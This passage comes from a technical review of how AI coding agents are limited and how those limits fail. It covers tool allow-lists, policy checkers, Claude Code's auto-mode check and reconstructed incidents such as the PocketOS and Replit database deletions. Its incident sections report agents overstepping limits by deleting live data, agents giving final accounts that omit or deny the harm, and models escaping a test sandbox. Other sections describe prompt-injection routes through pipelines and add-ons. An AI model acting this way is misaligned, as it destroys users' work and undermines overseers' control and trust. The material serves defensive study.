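This shows that the process can work and that a locked revision doesn't automatically go ahead. The failure rate is still unknown, because five pull requests are far too few to measure it and nobody tried to break the rules. The system's main designer also carried out the audit. Pang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they haven't yet tested whether the loops recover properly from an interruption.

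People kept control of production throughout. No loop could merge into the production branch or release to customers. The agents also weren't allowed to run database migrations, change production data or payment logic, or split live traffic. They reached the third rung of the five-rung scale, and only with a person's approval for each revision.

Other limits at MewDesign were weaker. Software checks the approvals, and each loop gets only some of the tools, but Pang and colleagues write that some prohibitions exist only as written instructions, which nothing below the agent enforces. The rule that only one loop works on an item at a time depends on the loops cooperating. A new commit could also arrive after a loop checks the latest revision but before it acts.

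A bigger weakness is that the agents write to GitHub through a person's account, so the records don't reliably show whether a comment came from the person or an agent. If that account is also on the list of approvers, an agent that posted the exact phrase would satisfy trusted(r.actor). Giving the agents separate accounts would fix this with little effort.

### Tool lists, policies and checked writes

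MewDesign's contracts cover more than its software enforces. A team can narrow such a gap by using the same file to describe an agent and to limit it. Agostino and D'Souza do this, borrowing a rule from radiation safety that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Each agent has a short text file listing its role, model and tools, and the software offers the model only those tools. Because the permissions are in an ordinary file, colleagues can review changes to them as they would review code.

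Short tool lists may also help agents choose correctly. Agostino and D'Souza cite experiments in which tool-calling accuracy fell from about 95% to about 25% as the number of tools rose from one to eight.

A tool list does little to limit an agent if one of the tools can run any shell command or Python script, because the agent can then do nearly everything its account allows. Coding agents usually need at least one such tool. Agostino and D'Souza tested 22 fairly small models on 115 tasks, and the models scored between 4% and 88%. These scores measure whether the agents finished the tasks, not whether the limits held against an agent that tried to exceed them.

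*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also limits the inputs that an agent can give a tool. One of its rules lets an agent send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, but only to Alice. For the lockout, a similar rule could allow edits in the login and test folders and forbid any edit to the CI configuration. A fixed procedure checks each call against the rules, without using a model, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

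Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes updates as the work proceeds. An attacker could get the model to loosen the rules through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads. Progent therefore passes every proposed update to a solver, a program that can determine exactly whether the new rules allow any call the old ones did not. Updates that widen the rules need approval, as only 6% did in the tests, and the rest take effect at once.

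Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. In both tests, the software automatically approved every widening of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo policies, the rate dropped to zero. Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before.

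None of these were coding tasks, and such rules are harder to write for coding. For example, a rule can allow the command that runs the tests, but that command runs any code the agent has put in them.

GitHub's agentic workflows run agents on a repository automatically. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent works in a container where it can read the repository but not write to it, and a firewall restricts its internet access. Its credentials stay in separate containers that make authenticated requests for it, so a hijacked agent cannot leak them.

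To open a pull request or post a comment, the agent adds a request to a queue. After the agent finishes, separate software checks the queue and discards any type of action that the workflow's author did not permit, limits the number of actions (to three pull requests per run, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted content. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* shows how the author declares the permitted writes in the workflow file, next to the agent's read permissions. By default, workflows also ignore pull requests from outside copies of the repository, where a stranger could plant instructions.

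| | ALARA | Progent | GitHub agentic workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The team, in each agent's file | A model for each task, plus any fixed rules from the team | The workflow's author |
| What the software checks | Which tool | Which tool, with which inputs | Type, number and content of each write |
| When it checks | Before the agent starts | Before each call | After the agent finishes |
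| Main gap | General tools such as a shell | Permitted calls with harmful effects | Bad code in a permitted pull request |

GitHub's design suits unattended jobs best. Writes happen after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot open a pull request, watch the CI fail and fix the problem in the same run. GitHub's description of the design includes no measurements of how many attacks get through.

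Read access can be a risk too. A workflow can read other repositories if its owner supplies a personal access token. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a July 2026 demonstration in which a planted public message steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. Either ability alone would have been fairly harmless.

### Approval prompts and automatic checks

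Some actions, such as deleting a folder, are too useful to forbid but too risky to always allow, because they can destroy work the user wanted to keep. Coding agents traditionally ask the user before each such action.

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

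A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task and were asked at one point to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than most users. Even so, an approval prompt that stops only one dangerous command in seven is a very weak safeguard. People are more careful with larger questions, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work.

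Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check. Actions that only read files go ahead, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo with version control. A model examines nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of other agents. It quickly allows or flags each action, and reasons at length only about the ones it flags. When it blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session it must return control to the user.

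The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. As a result, the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision, and text planted in a file can't reach it directly. But without this information, it sometimes lacks the context to judge an action.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Published error rates for auto mode's check vary widely.

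| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of agents going too far | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands from the 1,053-tester study | 11% | Not measured |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions the check examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |
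| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81.0% | Not reported |

The last two rows come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks designed so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The paper tested an early version of the check in April, and Anthropic has strengthened it since. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

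The spread still makes sense, because the check does well on commands that are dangerous whoever asked for them and badly on commands whose danger depends on what the user intended. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own misses, where the model usually identified an action as destructive but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise rewriting the branch's history.

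In the April test, the check also did not cover edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of the agents' changes. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly.

Making such a check stricter can cause it to block more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a check that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its normal setting and 18 of them in its strictest.

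Another option is to judge a command by its effects instead of its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. The same command text deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because someone wrote that project's build file that way.

A system called Caper saves a copy of the sandbox, runs the agent's command in the sandbox and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which addresses it tried to contact. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. On a benchmark of 682 tasks with hidden risks, harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of Caper's runs and in 14.8% to 21.2% of runs with six other systems. On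 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless.

Caper works only where the software can undo the command. It could safely try a script that wipes the lockout's test data, but not one that emails customers. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

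### Why permissions add up

Suppose two agents work on the lockout. One can edit code and tests but can't merge changes. The other can't edit anything, but it merges every change whose tests pass. If the first agent deletes a failing test, the remaining tests pass and the second agent merges the change. Neither agent could put untested code into the shared codebase alone, but together they can, even without intending to.

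*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) gives the general rule that a group of agents can reach whatever one agent with all their permissions could reach. If A and B are two agents' permissions, then

Reach(A ∪ B) ⊇ Reach(A) ∪ Reach(B).

Two agents can often bring about more together than they can separately, because one agent's output can satisfy a condition that the other was waiting for, even days later. Reviewing the agents one at a time misses these combined effects. A team can check for them by imagining a single agent with all the permissions and asking whether anyone would approve it. Most reviewers, for example, would worry about an agent that edits the tests and also merges whatever passes them.

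Agents can also gain access by asking another agent that already has it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrator to summarise some invoices, and one message contains planted text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential.

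*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that would prevent this: each agent gets only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of requests. Because the orchestrator's job was read-only, the finance agent would have been limited to reading. The rule is sound but awkward, because a merging agent couldn't merge at the request of a coding agent that lacks that permission. The authority to merge would have to come from somewhere else, such as a person's approval of one revision. The rule also wouldn't catch the deleted test, because the coding agent made no request and only changed a file that the other agent relied on.

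Limits can be lost when agents delegate work, even without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user withheld permission for certain actions, for example by asking for a draft referral letter that nobody was to send yet. The agents had the tools to take the forbidden actions. A single agent took one in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors above the workers and 19.8% with three levels, because supervisors passed on the goal but dropped the restriction. Networks of equal agents took forbidden actions in less than 1% of tasks, but they finished 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the supervised teams.

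The tasks weren't programming, but the hierarchy resembles Cursor's planners and workers. Xu and colleagues also tried a strong lead agent with weaker workers. That team took forbidden actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when every agent used the strong model. Cursor's cheapest database run also paired a strong planner with cheaper workers, so teams that save money this way may break more restrictions.

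Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, checking every proposed action against the user's original request, reduced violations for every model and lowered task completion by only 1.6 points overall. The second, passing a steadily narrowing set of permissions down the chain, much as the *Five-Plane* rule suggests, blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the tasks required and cut completion by up to 36.3 points. At least for now, checking against the original request seems more practical. Where the job allows it, removing the reserved tools from the workers altogether would be stricter than either.

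Claude Code's auto mode checks delegated work when one agent assigns it and again when the results come back. The orchestrator's instruction looks like a user message to the agent that receives it, so an unauthorised request would otherwise appear to have the user's consent. But *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that auto mode in the main session overrides any permission mode set for an individual subagent. A team that gave its release agent a stricter mode might wrongly believe it was in force.

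A policy can also cover the whole team. Shi and colleagues applied a single Progent policy to a coordinator and six specialist agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. No agent in that team could get around the policy by asking another to take a forbidden action. But a shared policy gives every agent the permissions that any one of them needs, so in the lockout example the coding agent could merge its own work. Shi and colleagues' design also allows a separate policy for each agent, and a software team would probably want both.

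## What damage has followed when agents had too much access?

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the job, and a single request then deleted the production volume in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too.

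The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of those customers, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS got all of it back. Railway keeps extra copies at another site in case of disasters, and the agent's request had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

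Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token belonged to PocketOS but disagree about why it could delete a database. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses. He writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could do more and offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, for one workspace or one project, but admits that the broadest kind was the easiest to end up with. Both could be mostly right, because the narrower tokens he describes limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A narrower token for changing the live site's web addresses would probably still have to work in production, where it could have deleted the database.

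When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible one whatever led to the action. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline to see whether agents would repeat them, and disregarded what the agents said about their own actions. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

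Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion, and a delay before the deletion took effect would have made it harmless. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

### Live systems taken for test ones

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, wiping and rebuilding a scratch database in the process. The agent gave the command the address of the live database instead of a scratch one, and the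 live database was destroyed.

The command reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt them from outdated instructions, so two newer tables disappeared. Backups and copies elsewhere preserved most of the data, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site. If the agent had worked on a copy of the database, with a credential that gave access to nothing else, the same mistake would have taken a few minutes to fix.

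In the September 2026 case, a developer had asked an agent to repair software for analysing stock options, which included rebuilding a test environment. The test folder contained links to folders of live files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted about 48,000 files behind them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and gives the time as 103 seconds. The deletion also damaged the project's git repository, leaving its history unrecoverable, and there was no remote copy. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the test folder would have blocked the deletion at the first link.

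In the best-known earlier case, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, during a code freeze in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In their reconstruction, the software's tests begin by recreating a table in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check a small fix wipes 1,206 live records. The freeze may have failed to protect the data because running tests doesn't look like changing anything.

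Large cloud companies have had such incidents too. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) cites a news article about two outages in 2025 at Amazon Web Services that involved the company's own AI coding tools. In one, an agent troubleshooting a problem chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment, and the service that analyses customers' costs was down for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues couldn't get any model to reproduce this incident, probably because the public reports describe the harmful command but not the conversation and tool output that came before it.

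### The misreading and the power to act on it

In each of these incidents, the agent misjudged its surroundings, which is a failure of capability, and its permissions were too broad, which let the mistake cause damage.

| Incident | Capability error | Permission error | One limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a production volume to fix a test problem | Could read a token with power over production | Keep the token out of the agent's reach |
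| Personal website, July 2026 | Named the live database as one to wipe | Could rewrite the live database | Give it a copy with a separate credential |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Took links for ordinary folders | Could delete files outside the test folder | Allow changes only in the test folder |
| Replit, July 2025 | Ran commands that wiped live data during a freeze | Development work used the live database | Separate the two databases |
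| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Chose to delete and recreate a live system | Could delete it without approval | Require approval for deletions |

The last column is easier to fill in after an incident than before one. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete a database. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 public reports in which a coding agent had crossed a boundary its user was relying on. In 17 of them, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. One user had put safety rules in a project folder, where the product's documentation said they could go. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one tool, but this agent edited files through shell commands.

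Only 3 of the 30 cases involved a control that the user had understood correctly and that failed. In one, a developer using Google's Gemini CLI wrote rules against deleting branches and confirmed that the product listed all 14 rules as active. The agent twice deleted a branch anyway. In the remaining 10 cases, users had treated a written instruction as if software enforced it, or hadn't known that the agent could do what it did. No report describes anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 cases the user noticed only after the damage. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these proportions don't apply to agents in general, but they suggest that a team should try to break each limit before relying on it.

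Agents can also lose their instructions during a job. Wang and colleagues mention a personal assistant, built on the open-source agent OpenClaw, whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. When the harness summarized a long conversation to shorten it, the summary left out that instruction, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. A mail credential that did not allow deletion would have prevented this even with the instruction lost.

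### Do better models remove the problem?

Crane anticipated the objection that he should have used a better model, and said he had used the best one on sale. The July case involved a newer model, Opus 5. Two anecdotes can't show whether the risk is falling. Wang and colleagues' work is more useful because they put several models in identical situations.

For each incident, AI agents built two offline copies of the original situation. One contained the hazard that the report blamed and the other did not. In the Replit case, the tests used the live database in one copy and a temporary one in the other. Each model then worked through both copies several times, and ordinary code checked whether the harm had occurred. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

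τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

In reconstructions of the Replit incident, the models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 without it. Across all 108 reconstructions, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

Some of the evidence suggests that better models do less harm. Older or weaker models did harm in 23 of the 51 reconstructions in which none of the five had. On 63 reconstructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is newer than the Claude model among the five, did harm in 12% of sessions, while the five ranged from 15% to 35%. (It didn't complete the other 45, mostly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.) Wang and colleagues also ran two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code, on ten reconstructions of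 destructive incidents. Neither did harm in any session on nine of the ten. In the Replit case, both stopped and asked for permission.

Both failed every time on the tenth task, which was to copy some files and delete the originals. The originals were empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud, so the copies were empty too, but they passed the check the user had asked for. Following instructions more carefully doesn't help with a hazard like this, because the instructions themselves are based on a mistaken view of the situation.

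Wang and colleagues attribute 75% of the variation in harm to differences between the incidents and only 2% to differences between models. The 2% figure comes from comparing five models of roughly the same period, none of them the strongest available by November 2026, so it doesn't measure how much a far better model would reduce harm.

A rough formula explains why better models and tighter limits aren't interchangeable. Suppose agents meet a hazard N times a year, misread it with probability p, and have enough access to turn the misreading into damage with probability q. The expected number of incidents is then

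N × p × q.

A better model lowers p, but companies respond by giving agents more work, which raises N. If p falls from 20% to 2% while N grows from 50 to 500, N × p stays at 10. If the agents have no credential that opens production, q is close to zero regardless of N and p. A team of a hundred agents has a larger N than one agent, so it needs a smaller q to be equally safe.

The experiments support this for access limits, with some qualifications. When Wang and colleagues added checks on tools, such as narrower credentials, lists of permitted actions and spending caps, the five models together did harm in 26 of 730 sessions, or about 4%. When they rewrote the scenarios to get around those checks, the figure rose to 98 of 352, or 28%. Most of the failed checks matched the form of an action, so a differently worded action with the same effect got through. Requiring a user's confirmation prevented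 all harm in 135 sessions, but the "user" was a program that approved only what the task called for, and the people in Anthropic's experiment, who rejected fewer than one dangerous command in seven, would have done far worse.

Warnings can make harm less likely without a new model. On the reconstructions that each model had failed most often, a note after every tool output stated both the hazard and its consequence ("the tests drop the production database"). This cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harm to 1 session in 40, but the other four models still did harm in up to 62% of sessions. Repeating the user's rule left the rate at 67% to 80%. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and by then removing the hazard is often easier.

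Stronger models can also get past limits that would have stopped weaker ones. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, during a hacking test in July 2026, used a previously unknown flaw to leave their sandbox and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test called for hacking skills, so it is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would try this. According to the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 of the agents involved exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that one agent had set up.

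Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed for their task. A configuration file listed a shared message board that nobody had told them to use. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none did. In another version, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. That version also mentioned scoring, so the higher rate doesn't show that the rule encouraged posting. Teams that want agents to stay separate, as Cursor does with its workers, therefore have to remove the shared channels, not just forbid their use.

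### Instructions planted in what agents read

Nobody intended the harm in the cases so far, but prompt injection, described earlier, involves an attacker. It works because a model receives its user's request and the text of a web page through the same channel, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text.

Development pipelines are exposed because anyone can report a bug in a public project or propose a change to it, and an agent that sorts the reports or reviews the changes reads whatever the stranger wrote. *GitInject* (2026), a study of such attacks on build pipelines, applies Simon Willison's test for a dangerous combination he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. A pipeline that holds the password for publishing releases, reads public bug reports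 and posts public comments meets all three conditions.

Removing any one of the three breaks the route. The GitHub design described earlier keeps secrets away from the agent that does the reading, but this isn't quite enough if later steps use that agent's output without checking it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted components for GitHub pipelines, distinguishes two routes. In the first, the planted text leads the agent itself to misuse a tool. In the second, the agent only produces an output, such as a summary or a label, and an ordinary script later acts on it with permissions the agent never had. A team that gave its agent read-only access could miss the second route.

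Packages and add-ons also contain instructions. Krebs on Security (2026) reports on a researcher who showed how easily a harmful add-on could spread through OpenClaw's public collection of "skills". In Wang and colleagues' reconstructions, malicious or altered components did more harm than any other cause, in 49% to 73% of sessions depending on the model. Instructions planted in ordinary text succeeded in 0% to 28%. The difference makes sense because a user who asks an agent to install a component has asked it to follow that component's instructions.

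In one reconstruction, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the software identified the approved tool only by its name, and in none of 16 when it also checked that the tool's description was unchanged.

Prompt injection accounts for most of the attacks researchers demonstrate but very few of the known accidents and losses. Of 89 demonstrated attacks in the collection by Wang and colleagues, 76 were prompt injections. Of 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. Current models are also better at ignoring planted text. When five models faced reconstructions of twelve attacks that had worked on real products, they did harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, although the planted text didn't always reach the model.

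This is some reassurance, but a stolen password is harder to notice than a deleted database. A successful theft through a pipeline may never become public, or may be recorded as an ordinary stolen credential. Defences against planted text also would not have stopped the other 62 incidents, because those involved no planted text.

### What incident counts can show

Three groups have tried to collect these incidents systematically.

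| Collection | Records at the start | Records kept | Real harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 253 | 199 | 62 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 602 | 487 | 87 |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 7,246 | 344 | 188 |

The last figure circulates most widely and has the weakest basis. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data-security company that benefits if agents look dangerous. They sorted the records with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. Their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the overlap. Some of the incidents are stalled robotaxis, which have little to do with software development. They think many cases never become public, which is very likely true.

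Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *The Agent Incident Registry*, although their employer also sells agent security. They require a source and a supporting quotation for every record, and they separate actual harm from harm that someone only showed to be possible. Only 184 of their 487 records involve actual harm.

The two academic-style collections differ on how often attackers were involved. Among incidents in which a generative AI system itself took a harmful action, Kumar and colleagues count 44 attacks in the wild and 34 cases without an adversary. Wang and colleagues find no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents. Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap, since Wang and colleagues exclude agents whose owners used them maliciously and put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. The claim that most harm comes from honest mistakes therefore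 holds for incidents like PocketOS, but it depends on which events one counts.

Individual records can be wrong as well. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, and 2 conflicted with their sources. One of the two came from October 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent for the loss of a finished season of Swedish television, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

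The PocketOS case shows how such errors spread. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports "significant data loss", though it is dated the day the data came back. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev still described some of the data as permanently lost. Later that year, Tom Smith wrote in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) that the agent had used a key for Amazon's cloud, which contradicts both Crane's and Railway's accounts.

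Even a perfect list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents did similar work safely. Cyera's 188 incidents would mean a rate of about one in 5,300 if agents changed live systems a million times in the period it covers, but about one in 5.3 million if they did so a billion times. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but this does not establish that the failure rate rose, because far more people were using agents by then and reporters had learned to look for these stories. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) and Yan both draw on problems that users reported on GitHub, so products with busy public issue pages will seem to fail more often.

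In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security, reported by Claw Times, 65% of organisations said that AI agents had caused at least one security incident in the past year. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as an incident, and an organisation with one minor incident in a million agent runs counts the same as one with a weekly outage.

None of these collections compares agents with people, who also sometimes delete the wrong database. A useful comparison would give both the same tasks and access and count harmful mistakes per thousand changes, including those caught in time. Until someone does this, a team can learn from the incidents which combinations of task and access are dangerous, but not whether replacing an engineer with an agent makes an outage more or less likely.

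## How do these systems detect and repair their own failures?

Agents' work can go wrong before release, during the run or in the live service, and each case needs a different repair. The code for the login lockout might fail a test while it is still in the agent's own copy. The agent's run might stop halfway because its machine crashes or a service it relies on goes down. Or the lockout might reach production and shut out customers who typed the right password.

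A faulty change is easiest to fix before release. Tests and reviews detect the fault before it reaches customers, and the agent can delete its copy of the code and start again. The main risk is that the agent keeps trying without making progress, so TheBotCompany limits the number of fix rounds. Recovering an interrupted run is harder because some of the work may already have taken effect elsewhere. Restoring a live service is hardest because the outage affects customers while the agent investigates, and a wrong repair can make it worse.

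### Recovering an interrupted run

An agent that crashes after step nine of fourteen loses everything that was only in its context. Jarmak recommends storing the plan, the result of each step and a log of events outside the agent, so that a replacement can continue. Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, reports that a system built this way completes 99.9% of about 25,000 diagnostic jobs a month, including some that a second worker takes over partway through. (That figure counts finished jobs, not correct diagnoses.)

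The stored record should come from the systems the agent changed, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Jarmak retells the story of a resumed agent that found a clean working copy and a nearly complete task list, although the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining steps and reported that it had finished, also without changing anything. Comparing the revisions before and after would have exposed this immediately.

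Many interruptions last only seconds, so the usual response is to retry. If the service is failing because it is overloaded, though, rapid retries add to the load. Harnesses therefore wait longer after each failure. Calboreanu (2026), in *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration*, gives a typical formula for the delay:

t_n = min(t_max, t_0 × 2ⁿ) × (1 + ε)

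Here n counts the retries from zero, and ε is a random number between −0.10 and 0.10. With a first delay of 2 seconds and a maximum of 60, the waits are about 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, then 60 each time. Without ε, fifty agents that lost the same service together would all retry at the same moment.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that repair live services, includes one in which excessive retries prolong an overload. Calls between services time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, while customers send 3,000 requests a second. A short burst of extra load makes every call time out, and the retries, which could reach 90,000 a second, keep the service overloaded after the burst ends.

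A circuit breaker blocks further requests to a service after several failures in a row (three in Calboreanu's system). This gives the service time to recover and stops agents from spending money on hopeless attempts. The breaker doesn't find the cause of the failures. It can also hold up good work, so when one trips, Calboreanu's system still publishes the items it has already verified.

### When a deployment succeeds but the reply never arrives

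A retry is safe only if doing the step twice has the same effect as doing it once. Engineers call such a step idempotent. For example, "send 10% of traffic to the new version" is safe to retry, but "send 5 percentage points more" is not, because running it twice adds 10 points instead of 5.

Deploying the same revision twice looks harmless too, but it may not be:

1. At 14:00, a release agent asks the deployment service to put revision 3e8, which contains the lockout, into production. The service finishes after 40 seconds, but the harness stopped waiting after 30 and recorded a timeout.
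2. At 14:01, another agent releases revision b71, which includes the lockout and fixes an urgent fault on the payment page.
3. At 14:02, the first agent's harness retries. The service deploys 3e8 again, which replaces b71 and brings back the payment fault.

The timeout meant only that the harness had received no reply in time. The deployment could have failed, succeeded or still been running. Assuming success would also have been risky, because the records might have listed the lockout as live when it wasn't.

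An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating a deployment. The harness attaches a name such as "release-lockout-3e8" to the request and reuses it for every retry. The deployment service stores the name with the result. When the retry arrives at 14:02, the service finds the stored name and returns the earlier result without deploying anything, so b71 stays live.

As Jarmak explains, if the harness made a new key for each attempt, the service would treat the retry as new work. If the key were only the agent's name, the service would ignore that agent's next release. The service also has to reserve the key before it starts deploying. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrived together, the service could find no stored result for either and deploy both.

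Keys don't cover requests from an agent that has been replaced without being notified. A harness might stop waiting for a slow agent and start a replacement while the first agent's request is still on its way. Jarmak borrows a remedy from Chubby, Google's system for coordinating access to shared resources. Each new owner of a task gets a higher number, and the receiving service rejects any request with an earlier owner's number.

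For services that don't accept keys, the harness can check what is live before it retries. In this example, it would find b71 and would need the deployment history to learn that 3e8 had gone out first. If it still can't establish what happened, it should record the outcome as unknown and ask a person. Jarmak tested this by killing a worker after it had requested a merge but before it had recorded the result. An unguarded version requested the merge again and reported success, while a guarded version made one request, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. The guarded version's report was more accurate, although it would lower the measured success rate.

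Netflix's experience suggests that retries written piece by piece are unreliable. According to its engineers, about 4% of its cloud deployments failed because of temporary faults, even though the software already had retries. The rate fell to 0.0001% after Netflix adopted a workflow engine, which records every step and reissues unfinished ones. Making the steps idempotent also exposed faults in the old retries. Jarmak notes that these are Netflix's own measurements, and that Netflix changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

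### A closed loop built around Jira

Calboreanu's system uses most of these techniques in one pipeline. It manages about 1,600 tasks for a 1.29-million-line application at The Swift Group, where Calboreanu works. The tasks are in Jira, an issue tracker, and seven scheduled programs called lanes work through them.

| Lane | Runs every | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Hour | Reads planning documents and updates the task list |
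| 2. Code audit | 2 hours | Scans the code for problems without changing it |
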